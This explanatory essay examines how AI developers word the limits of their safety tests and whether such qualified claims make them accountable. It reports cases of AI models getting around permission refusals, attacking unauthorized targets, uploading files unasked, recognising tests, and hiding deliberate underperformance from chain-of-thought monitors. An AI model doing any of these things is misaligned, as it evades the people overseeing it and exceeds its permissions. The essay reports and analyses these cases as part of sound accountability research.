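# How AI developers describe the limits of their safety and evaluation guarantees, and whether those claims are accountable

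## What developers publish about safety, and what accountability requires

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and several other companies that build advanced AI models test them before release and publish documents about the results. They describe what a model can do, which dangers they looked for and which safeguards they added, and they often acknowledge that the tests left questions open. A safety claim is a developer's published statement about how dangerous a model is or how well its safeguards work. A qualified claim is a safety claim that includes its own limits, such as its scope, its uncertainty or what the developer did not test. People who study these documents disagree about whether such claims make a company answerable to anybody. Following this disagreement requires some knowledge of what the documents are and what scholars mean by accountability in the strict sense.

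### The documents

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers publish a one- to two-page "model card" with each trained model they release. The proposal was prompted by commercial face recognition systems whose disproportionate errors on historically marginalised groups were discovered only after the systems were in use. A card would state the model's intended uses and the uses outside that scope, under a heading modelled partly on warning labels for food and toys. It would also break down test results by characteristics such as age, sex and skin type, and end with caveats. The cards were meant for other developers, organisations considering adopting a model, policymakers, and people affected by a model, who might use the card to pursue remedies. Companies would not have to disclose proprietary training techniques.

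The two sample model cards covered a model that detects smiles and a model that detects toxic comments. Each model does one job, and the format is a poor fit for a chatbot that can write code, discuss chemistry and operate other software. *EvalCards* (2025), a proposal for standard reporting of evaluations (structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do), finds no dedicated place for safety evaluations in the model card template.

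The system card began as a response to a different gap. A description of one model leaves out most of a product, which usually combines several models with other software and human decisions. In *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*, Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues (2022) proposed a document that would cover the whole system. Meta, their employer, tried the idea on the ranking of posts in the Instagram feed, and wrote in *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) that it hoped both experts and ordinary users would understand the result. Meta also warned that too much detail could help people attack the system, a reason developers still give for withholding information.

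A year later, OpenAI borrowed the name for a document with a different purpose. Its *GPT-4 System Card* (March 2023) is mostly about dangers. OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts probe the model, and it helped the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, run a preliminary test of whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources on its own. The conclusion was that it probably could not yet do so. OpenAI added that the card "is not comprehensive" and that the examples were hand-picked.

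Developers usually publish a system card for each major model around the time of its release. Samadi (2026), in *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability*, lists its readers as users who want to know the model's limits, policymakers, safety researchers, journalists, and business customers looking for assurance. He also points out that the company controls the document about its own product. Developers use different names for these documents. Google DeepMind published a model card for Gemini 3 Pro and a separate report under its safety framework, while Meta published a "Safety & Preparedness Report" for Muse Spark. Samadi, in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, studies these alongside OpenAI's and Anthropic's system cards, which seems right because they serve much the same purpose.

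A safety framework is a policy that an AI developer writes before it knows what its next model will be able to do. In it, the developer states which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. The Alignment Research Center first suggested such policies, according to Anthropic's *UK AI Safety Summit*, and Anthropic was the first major AI company to publish one, on 19 September 2023. The policy concerned catastrophes, such as those causing thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage (Anthropic, 2023). Anthropic called it a public commitment meant to establish "clear expectations and accountability". In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic also described it as a set of protocols "that we are unilaterally adopting". Both descriptions can be true, but they leave open how a company can be held accountable for a policy it adopts unilaterally.

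Other developers followed. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, lists twelve companies with a framework, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that the European Union's code of practice for AI and a Californian statute both refer to these policies. Companies also revise them. METR's list includes a second version from OpenAI and a third from Google DeepMind, so anyone who checks a system card against a framework has to find out which version applied at the time.

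The two remaining documents contain more argument. A risk report is a periodic document in which a developer argues how large the risk from its models is. Unlike a system card, it need not wait for a launch. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic moved to version 3.0 of its policy, which it built around such reports.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Stelling and colleagues treat it as one way for a developer to supply positive evidence of safety when security measures and barriers to misuse no longer suffice. The developer writes it for whoever has to accept or reject the argument, such as the company's own managers or an outside reviewer. The developer has to explain how the results support the conclusion, whereas a system card can list results and state a conclusion with little explanation of how they connect.

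### From a test to a release

A safety framework turns test results into decisions using a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards. For example, to test whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the developer's staff, sometimes with outside experts, give it relevant tasks and compare the results with the threshold. If the model has reached the threshold, the company adds protection. Anthropic (2023) distinguishes between deployment standards and security standards. The first cover measures such as filters on user requests, and the second cover measures such as controls against theft of the model. Managers then decide whether the remaining risk is low enough to release the model. Stelling and colleagues describe the core of this process as an "if-then" relationship. According to Samadi, it led Anthropic in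 May 2025 to release Claude Opus 4 under the ASL-3 standard and Claude Sonnet 4, a model from the same family, under the less strict ASL-2. OpenAI likewise treated its GPT-5 thinking model as highly capable in biology and chemistry and applied the safeguards for that level.

Comparing test results with a framework's thresholds requires most of the judgement, because the thresholds are described in words and test scores seldom settle whether a model has reached them. A developer that cannot show that its model is below a threshold may treat it as if it had crossed, which is called precautionary classification. The opposite error is harder to see from outside. If the tests understate what a model can do, the company is still following its own policy when it finds no threshold crossed and releases the model without adding safeguards.

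### The promises of 2023 and 2024

Developers have also promised governments that they would report. In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted a list of voluntary commitments from the Biden administration (Fortune, *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI agree to follow AI safety rules*, 2023). Eight more companies joined in September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023).

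The sixth commitment in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) is the one relevant to safety claims. Under it, the companies agree to publish reports for all significant new public releases within scope. Each report should cover the safety evaluations, significant limitations in performance, effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

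The promise applies only to models more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time, so a company that only catches up with its rivals owes no report under it. Companies need to disclose evaluations of dangerous capabilities only to the extent that public disclosure is responsible. The text contains no penalty and names no body to receive the reports. The White House itself called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations.

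The second promise dates from the AI summit in Seoul. The British government published the commitments on 21 May 2024 in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and counted 16 signatories, from the United States, China, the Middle East and Europe, in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The signatories affirmed the pledge to report capabilities and limitations publicly, and went further than the companies had in 2023. According to the full text in AGORA's copy of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each organisation undertook to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. It also undertook not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds. A closing note adds that "it should be possible to assess whether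 thresholds have been breached", but does not specify who would assess this.

Two passages in the Seoul text weaken its commitments. The first lets signatories withhold information if they judge that publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit for society. In the second, under the heading that organisations "are accountable" for developing AI safely, signatories promise to keep their other commitments, including by setting up *internal* accountability and governance frameworks. A company can do that without explaining itself to anyone outside, so whether it would be accountable depends on how the word is defined.

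### What accountability requires

In politics, "accountability" often means little more than good conduct. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), wanted a definition that would let researchers check whether accountability is present. He defines it as a relationship in which an actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about the institutions of the European Union, but his definition allows the actor to be any organisation.

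The forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a single journalist, and it need not be the actor's superior. The obligation need not be legal either. Bovens counts press conferences, and even voluntary audits that an organisation imposes on itself, so the fact that the Washington and Seoul promises are voluntary does not by itself rule out accountability. Consequences can also be informal. Bovens gives the example of Edith Cresson, a European commissioner accused of nepotism and corruption. She had to answer in court, but the publicity also destroyed her public image and her career. The forum need not impose the consequences itself, since an ombudsman may expose a failure and leave parliament to act.

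This definition is broad in many ways, but Bovens insists on two points. One is that the actor must face possible consequences. Some scholars disagree and would require only reporting, justification and debate. Bovens replies that the possibility of a sanction, even if never imposed, distinguishes being held to account from merely providing information. AI developers would come closer to meeting the looser standard, since several of them report at length and defend their reasoning in public.

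Bovens also regards transparency as a precondition of accountability, not a substitute for it. The actor has to explain itself to a specific forum that can scrutinise the explanation. A company that puts a system card on its website is addressing the general public, and no one in particular has the task of reading it and asking what is missing. The actor must also feel obliged to come forward, "instead of being at liberty to provide any account whatsoever".

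### Four questions to ask of a safety claim

Bovens's definition describes a relationship, while a system card consists of sentences. To get from one to the other it helps to ask what a sentence would need if a forum were to hold its author to account for it. The forum could not pass judgement on a claim that no event could contradict. It could not question the claim usefully without some access to the evidence. The developer would have to owe the explanation to someone, and something would have to be at stake. That gives four questions:

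1. Is the claim specific enough to be wrong?
2. Can an outsider check it?
3. Is it owed to anyone?
4. Does anything follow if it fails?

A developer could truthfully write "our tests found no serious risk" in a system card if its staff gave the model forty hacking tasks and the model failed them all. Four months after the release, a criminal could still use that model to break into a hospital's computers.

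The sentence is still true because it reports only what the tests found, which was nothing. The word "serious" doesn't make the sentence easier to prove false, because the company set no threshold for it and could say that a break-in at one hospital doesn't qualify. The sentence would be false only if the tests had found something alarming and the company had hidden it.

To check the claim, an outsider would need the forty tasks, and would need to know which version of the model the staff tested and whether its safeguards were on. Safeguards can change the results. OpenAI reported on both an early version of GPT-4 with few safeguards and the version it launched, and the launched version behaved much more safely in most cases. If a company refers only to "our tests", readers cannot tell which kind of model it tested.

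The company did not owe the claim to the hospital, which was never party to any agreement. If the company published the card voluntarily, no one had grounds to demand that it include the sentence. The company might still face a consequence, since a newspaper could embarrass it, and Bovens counts bad publicity as a consequence. But the company could accurately reply that it had reported only what its tests found. The newspaper would have to criticize it for an assurance that readers inferred from the sentence but that the company never quite gave.

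More careful writing could fix part of this. The card might say that the model, with its safeguards off, completed none of forty listed tasks, and that the company had not tested attacks on hospital systems. Real cards are sometimes this precise. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), about a model that can interpret images, says the company does not consider the current version fit for "any medical function", and a doctor with a set of scans could test whether that warning is justified. Such precision makes a claim easier to check and contradict, but the doctor's right to an answer from OpenAI, or a penalty for a mistake, would have to come from outside the document.

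## How developers word the limits of their tests and safeguards

Developers qualify their safety claims in a few ways. They say that they did not find a danger or cannot rule it out. They rate a risk as low, call a test result a lower bound, or list what they left untested. In newer documents, they also warn that a model may have detected that it was being tested, and that its written reasoning may not reveal what it intends to do. Some developers reserve the right to change their safeguards later.

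OpenAI supplies the most examples because its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, uses nearly all of these forms. Anthropic supplies many of the others. This section relies on Samadi's comparison of eight release documents from the four companies for the substance of Google DeepMind's and Meta's claims.

### "We did not find"

Before releasing Astra, OpenAI tested whether it would try to get around a refusal in simulated office tasks where a second model had just denied permission for an action. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, tried in 5% of runs at its highest effort setting, and Astra never did. In another test, OpenAI gave the models extremely hard hacking problems and planted an easier target nearby that they had no permission to attack. At the highest effort setting, Sol attacked the easier target in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none.

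These results cover only particular runs, and a single attempt that OpenAI had overlooked would contradict them. OpenAI acknowledges that the zero rate "does not establish that Astra would respect every authorization boundary" in real-world settings. The company expanded its discussion of these limits on 9 September, six days after the release.

Test results can depend heavily on the setting. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models, gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment. When the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When they more explicitly forbade internet access, it did so in 2 of 500. A developer that ran only the second version could truthfully report a rate close to zero.

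Developers sometimes make a claim about the model itself without mentioning their tests. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* states that the coding model GPT-5.2-Codex "does not reach High capability" in cybersecurity. According to Samadi, Google DeepMind similarly stated that Gemini 3 Pro did not reach any of the company's Critical Capability Levels, its name for capability thresholds. Such statements claim more than "we did not find", because an outsider who got the model to perform above the threshold would contradict them, whatever the developer's own tests had shown. In that respect, it is easier to hold a company to these statements than to a report that its tests found nothing.

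### "We cannot rule out"

In May 2025, Anthropic could not determine whether Claude Opus 4 was above or below its threshold for models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It had judged the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet to be far enough below the threshold. Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some of the tasks used as proxies for weapons work, and some outside testers told Anthropic that the new model performed in a qualitatively different way from anything they had tested before.

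Anthropic applied the ASL-3 Standard, its stricter set of safeguards, to Opus 4 without proof that the model had crossed the threshold for them. It wrote in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it "could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard" and applied the safeguards "as a precautionary measure" while it was still studying whether the model needed them.

Precautionary classification reverses the burden of proof. An unclear test result brings in stronger safeguards, and anyone who wants to keep the weaker ones has to show that the model is below the threshold. If a company instead strengthened its safeguards only when tests showed that a model had crossed the threshold, an unclear result would leave the ordinary safeguards in place until someone showed that the model was dangerous. Samadi describes three possible outcomes in Anthropic's reasoning: the tests can rule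 a model out, rule it in, or leave it in a middle zone, as they did with Opus 4.

Anthropic also gave a practical reason, explaining that it takes longer to determine a model's status as the model approaches a threshold. A company that waited for a clear answer would have to delay the release or launch with the weaker safeguards.

OpenAI took the same approach two months later with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a web browser and other software. OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, rates a model High in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT agent System Card* that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could do this, but treated it as High anyway. An OpenAI employee quoted by Fortune (2025) said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without comprehensive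 safeguards. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommended the approach to other developers in *Risky Business*. OpenAI later repeated the system card's sentence about evidence, almost word for word, for its GPT-5 thinking model.

In February 2026, OpenAI used the same wording about cybersecurity. It had said that GPT-5.2-Codex was below the High threshold, but it was less sure about the next version. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, OpenAI again said it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold, but that it "cannot rule out the possibility", so it treated the model as High. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, dropped this qualification on social media, calling GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026). Someone who read only his post would think OpenAI had established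 that the model reached the threshold, when it had only failed to rule this out.

With Astra, the question was whether the model had reached Critical, OpenAI's higher threshold. A model reaches it in cybersecurity if, with no human help beyond a general goal, it can find previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected real-world systems and build working attacks on them. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from start to finish, likewise given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" this level. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after several days of tests and expert assessments. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and extended its monitoring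 to all uses in which the model acts on its own, including training.

By the release on 3 September, OpenAI had decided that Astra met the Critical threshold, so it no longer needed the precautionary wording. OpenAI described experiments in which its experts supervised Astra but gave it no technical hints. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a widely used browser. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. Astra also found a way to gain higher privileges on a hardened operating system within 12 hours. Irregular, an outside security laboratory, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets in its own tests of Astra, so OpenAI's experiments are stronger evidence for the Critical rating.

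The biology question has stayed open much longer. Fourteen months after ChatGPT agent, OpenAI still wrote that Astra should be "precautionarily treated as High", and that laboratory studies might change this conclusion. The difference is probably due in part to the kind of evidence available in each field. A working attack produced by a model is direct proof that the model can produce one. To show that a model would help a novice make a biological weapon, researchers have to study what people can do in a laboratory with its help, or rely on question sets that only partly resemble the real work.

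"We cannot rule out" is a statement about what the developer knows, so it remains true whether the model later turns out to be harmless or dangerous. To contradict it, a critic would have to show that the developer already had enough evidence to exclude the danger, or had proof of the danger and was understating it. The classification that follows is easier to check, because the developer has said it will apply particular safeguards, and an outsider can ask whether they are in place and whether they work.

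The change in the burden of proof determines which safeguards a model gets, but Anthropic and OpenAI still released all five models in this sequence. The developer also decides how much evidence is enough to rule out a danger, and can demand less at the next threshold up. OpenAI, for example, gave Astra four tests for the Critical level in biology. Astra scored below the threshold on all of them, and OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical.

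Three of those tests were new, and OpenAI wrote that setting thresholds for them was difficult. In one, the model had to predict how small changes to a human protein would affect its function. Astra scored 0.40 against a preliminary threshold of 0.60, which OpenAI had chosen after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. The low scores are evidence that Astra lacks the capability. But OpenAI had required this kind of doubt to count against the model at the High threshold, and it did not require that here.

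### Ratings without numbers

Some developers rate a risk instead of saying whether a model has crossed a threshold. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) reported a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk that Anthropic's models would act on their own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe.

A rating like this is hard to check against events. A catastrophe would not prove it wrong, because very unlikely events sometimes occur, and several years without one would also be consistent with a considerably higher risk. Without a number, readers cannot say how many incidents would be too many.

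The reasons behind the rating are easier to test. Bowman and colleagues were moderately confident that Claude Opus 4 had no consistent dangerous goals and that it could not reliably carry out complex sabotage without being caught. Evidence that it could do so would have undermined their conclusion. An incident with a newer model would matter less, because the report covers the risk in the summer of 2025 and is mainly about Opus 4. They also say they are estimating the existing risk, not arguing that it falls below a level fixed in advance, so a reader who accepts the "very low" rating still does not know whether the risk is low enough.

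OpenAI gave GPT-4o an overall rating of medium. According to Samadi, the highest category score determined the overall rating, and the model scored medium for persuasion and lower in the other categories. Readers can at least trace the overall rating back to one result, but Samadi worries that they will remember the label and forget the test that produced it.

Meta rated Muse Spark before and after adding safeguards. It judged that the model had probably reached a high-risk category in chemistry and biology without them, and that they reduced the risk to an acceptable level for use in Meta AI, its assistant. Rating the model twice makes the claim easier to question, because an outsider who got past the safeguards would know which part of the argument had failed. But Meta decides what counts as "acceptable", so it could learn of such a failure and still consider the remaining risk acceptable.

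### Lower bounds and untested ground

Testers may fail to bring out everything a model can do. OpenAI warns that its evaluations of Astra "represent a lower bound on potential capabilities", since different prompts, further training or longer runs might reveal more. Samadi found the same caveat in OpenAI's earlier card for o1. A lower bound means that the model can do at least what it did in the test, so if a user later gets more out of it, that is consistent with the developer's warning.

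A model's classification can depend on the difference between its measured score and its true one. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge, and experts set a baseline of 80%. Astra scored 63.33%, but it had declined to answer many of the questions fully because OpenAI trains its models to be cautious with this material. When OpenAI counted all those responses as correct, the score rose to 90%. OpenAI used the higher score, though the model's real ability could be anywhere between the two, above or below the baseline.

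Someone could contradict a lower bound only by showing that the test made the model look more capable than it is. OpenAI suspects this happened with Astra's full score on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser component into attacks. It thinks some of the score may come from exposure to older flaws during training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. The score is therefore not a clean lower bound on how well Astra handles unfamiliar problems, although Astra also beat Sol by a wide margin on flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended.

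Other caveats limit what the claim covers. When Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 safeguards, its filters covered only biological weapons, although the ASL-3 threshold also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. Anthropic also did not intend the filters to block single, commonly available facts such as the chemical formula of sarin, so a user who got that formula from Opus 4 would not have shown that the safeguards had failed at their stated task. A statement of scope is wrong only if the tests or safeguards covered less than the developer said. If it is accurate, fewer events can embarrass the company, and customers also learn more precisely what they can rely on.

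Some of these statements are too general to be useful. Almost no one would dispute Anthropic's statement about its filters that "No classifier is perfect". But Anthropic also reported that outside participants and other testers had found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its restrictions), and that it had identified fixes for them. That is more useful, because a reader can ask what the jailbreaks were and try them again.

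In its Astra card, OpenAI admits an equally specific gap in its testing. The company had developed tests of whether its agents, models that carry out tasks with some independence, make unwanted contact with one another. None of these tests measured contact between agents working for the same user in the same copy of Codex, its coding tool. OpenAI described such contact as "a behavior we noticed in internal testing". The company disclosed the gap, but a customer could reasonably ask why it released the model before measuring a behaviour it had already seen.

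### When the model notices the test

Evaluation awareness is another problem, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it. To estimate how Astra would act in everyday use, OpenAI had it redo the final step of 54,218 past coding tasks from OpenAI staff. Astra's reasoning contained signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. In the original runs, which used a mixture of models, the figure was 0.76%.

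Apollo Research, an outside group that looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models, found a much higher rate of evaluation awareness. Astra expressed awareness of being evaluated in 50.6% of Apollo's samples at the highest effort setting. Apollo also had only three days to test the model. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about whether Astra was safe.

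When developers warn that a model may recognise tests, they mean that its test results may not carry over to ordinary use. They do not say whether suspecting a test makes the model behave better, or differently at all. Researchers could answer this if they had tests that the model could not distinguish from real work, and found the same behaviour in both. OpenAI tried a simpler check on two models, Astra and Sol, by setting aside the tasks in which either had mentioned a test and comparing the rest. Astra still received about 57% fewer flags than Sol for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission. This is reassuring, but the models may have suspected a test in the remaining tasks without writing it down.

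Models like Astra write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act, and OpenAI's monitoring systems check it for signs of bad behaviour. The company reports that Astra is "less likely to include incriminating information" in this reasoning than Sol. Astra also has much more control over what it writes there. When OpenAI told the models to follow odd rules in their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, Astra obeyed 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1% in passages of roughly a thousand tokens (pieces of words). When told to think about anything except a history question, Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered the question correctly.

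OpenAI instructed both Sol and Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that they were doing so. A monitor that read only the models' reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to reliably catch Astra underperforming covertly. A low score on a dangerous-capability test might then mean that the model chose to do badly, which could undermine several of the other claims. Because OpenAI had asked for the deception, the experiments show that Astra can hide deliberate mistakes but give little evidence of how often it would do so unasked.

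Other developers have given similar warnings. Samadi notes that Anthropic showed users Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning but admitted limits to how faithfully it reflected what the model was doing.

Examples of honest reasoning, however many, cannot disprove the statement that a model's reasoning *may* hide something. OpenAI also says it does not think Astra can hide complex reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text. A researcher could prove the company wrong by getting the model to do this.

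Along with its warning, OpenAI promises that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it has new ways to show that its models behave well in unfamiliar situations. It gives no figure for the limit, so outsiders cannot yet tell whether its next model has crossed it. OpenAI plans to say more in the coming months.

### Clauses that let the company change its safeguards

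A developer can also qualify its commitments. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it added that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to this line. According to The Decoder, any adjustment must not increase the overall level of risk. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

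Anthropic reserved a similar freedom when it released Claude Opus 4. It wrote that it might change its ASL-3 measures as it learned more, and that "we may also turn off these measures" if it determined that a model did not cross the threshold. Anthropic had applied the measures as a precaution, so the reason for them would be gone if further study showed that a model was less capable than the company feared. Keeping them would also have a drawback, because the filters sometimes block legitimate requests.

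OpenAI's clause is harder to justify in this way. OpenAI learns nothing new about how dangerous its own model is from a competitor's release. The best argument for the clause is that stricter safeguards on one model prevent less harm when criminals can use an equally capable one elsewhere. But a second poorly protected model could still make things worse, for example by giving attackers another tool when the first company fixes its own model. The condition about overall risk seems to address this, but applying it would require an estimate of how much risk the whole industry creates.

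Both companies wrote only that they "may" act, so neither would contradict itself by using its clause or by never using it. Anthropic would break its conditions if it turned off the safeguards without first determining that the model was below the threshold. OpenAI would break its conditions if it relaxed its requirements and overall risk rose. An outsider could more easily investigate a breach by Anthropic, because it would concern one model and a decision that Anthropic should be able to document.

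These clauses also affect how long the other claims last. A customer who reads that a model has High safeguards learns what the company decided to do at release. The customer would have to check again a year later to know whether the same safeguards are still in place.

### Developers that say less

Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 3 Pro is much shorter than the Claude or Astra cards. It includes limitations and known issues, but on dangerous capabilities it mainly gives the conclusion that the model reached none of the thresholds. A separate report defines those thresholds and explains the decision. Samadi thinks splitting the material can work if readers can easily get from one document to the other. He sees a weakness when the card circulates on its own, because its readers then get the conclusion without the evidence they need to question it.

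The eight documents Samadi compares include none from xAI, Microsoft, Amazon or NVIDIA, all of which METR lists as having a safety framework. His comparison therefore cannot show how well, if at all, these four companies describe the limits of their tests. The many caveats from OpenAI and Anthropic also don't show that their models are less safe than others, since critics have less to quote from a developer that publishes fewer of its doubts.

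## The view that open admission of limits makes developers accountable

Defenders of qualified claims think a developer gives outsiders something they can use to hold it to account when it explains where its tests fall short, but not when it keeps quiet.

Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR in 2023 on the original idea of safety frameworks, made much of this case in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024). He was then a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, and joined Anthropic full-time the following month. He discloses in the article that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He therefore has a stake in the practices he defends, but he also knows first-hand how they work. The companies make other parts of the argument.

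### Why an honest claim needs limits

Risk assessment is easier in older industries. Karnofsky gives the example of nuclear power, where the American regulator quantifies a limited set of dangers, those that could damage the reactor core. Drug makers run studies that measure predefined signs of benefit and harm.

A developer that wants to know whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon has much less evidence to use. It would need to know which weapons the model could help with, what kind of attacker would benefit, and by how much. In 2024, Karnofsky wrote that there were no past cases to study and no statistics for estimating how often such attacks would happen. He thought good answers might come only after dangerous models existed.

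Further research has not settled the question for Anthropic. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a post giving his personal views, Karnofsky writes that the company applied its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. More than nine months later, he says, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite a well-funded randomised trial.

Test scores can also mislead developers. Anthropic's *Evaluating AI systems* describes results that were "technically unbiased" but "completely useless", and warns that a score can appear to show progress when there has been none.

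If the science is this immature, a company that guaranteed its model was safe would be claiming knowledge that nobody has. That is hard to dispute, but it is only a reason to word the claim carefully and doesn't show that the company should release the model. Some people conclude from the same uncertainty that AI development should wait until risk management matures. Karnofsky answers that this could take decades.

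### What outsiders can do with an admission

On 16 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would regularly publish reports of misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* says the company had published earlier findings to inform researchers, other developers, policymakers and the public. According to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, OpenAI also argues that examples of misalignment can "reveal weaknesses in safeguards" and help other developers anticipate problems as their models reach similar abilities.

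A case in The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* shows how disclosure could help. In October 2025, OpenAI was testing whether a model could cite publicly available data. When the model could not find what it needed, it uploaded a file to a hosting service and later tried to cite that file in its answer. A competitor that reads about this can look for the same behavior in its own tests, and a business that lets an AI agent handle confidential documents can block uploads.

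Kai Chen, OpenAI's head of alignment research, argued for disclosure on the grounds that decisions about AI development "need evidence that people outside the companies building frontier models can ...". This goes further than warning users, because outsiders who can examine the evidence can also question the company's judgement, which Bovens says a forum must be able to do.

A published promise also lets people compare what a company does with what it said earlier. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4, its next level of safeguards, by the time it reached ASL-3. When it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections in May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* argued that the company had not kept this promise. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to a revision from October 2024. Anthropic later added that its current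 policy defined the capability thresholds for ASL-4, but Obsolete replied that the detailed warning tests Anthropic had originally promised were still missing. Obsolete could make this argument only because Anthropic had published the original text.

The record may influence a company's staff before any journalist looks at it. Anthropic published a report explaining why it believed its safeguards met the ASL-3 standard. Karnofsky says that when colleagues consider changing those safeguards, people often point out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. This is some evidence that publication affects conduct, but it comes from one employee who helped write the report, and he doesn't name a change that Anthropic dropped for this reason.

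### Karnofsky's case for publishing early

Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) describes commitments in safety frameworks to strengthen safeguards if a model gains a specified ability. In one example, that ability is advising a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. A company that makes this commitment can avoid costly protections for models that pose no such risk.

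The early commitments were often vague, and the companies presented them as preliminary. Google DeepMind called its 2024 framework "exploratory" and expected it to change significantly as the company learned more. It hoped that starting early would help it prepare for risks that models did not yet pose. OpenAI marked its framework "Beta" and called its threshold estimates "speculative". Anthropic called its commitments "our current best guess".

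Karnofsky compares these policies to a minimum viable product, the rough first version that a software company releases so it can find and fix the faults. AI companies don't wait for a complete analysis of a model's abilities before they sell it, and he wants them to develop their risk policies with the same urgency.

He accepts that the policies lack features of risk management in older industries, but he thinks the realistic alternative was to do very little until people understood the risks much better. He therefore suggests that critics spend less time on the lack of rigour and more on how often a company revises its framework, and on whether it lists the important questions it cannot yet answer and eventually resolves them.

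Companies can fall short of this standard. Karnofsky himself found few public revisions by December 2024, and many companies had published no commitments. Laws are harder to revise than company policies because every change starts a new political fight, but he suggests that governments could require broad practices, such as outside audits, and let companies work out the details.

Counting revisions can mislead because a company can revise a policy to make it weaker. In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its implied commitment to pause development. Karnofsky asked people to judge the change on its merits, while a commenter on his post called it "a meaningful breaking of a promise". Critics can't judge a revision on its merits without some idea of what a good policy would contain, so they have to return to the questions about rigour that Karnofsky had encouraged them to set aside.

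Frequent revision also makes the published record less useful, because a company that has replaced a promise can answer, as Anthropic's spokesperson did, that the old text is out of date. Critics can still ask why the promise changed, but they can no longer simply point to a breach of current policy.

### Why companies keep some evidence private

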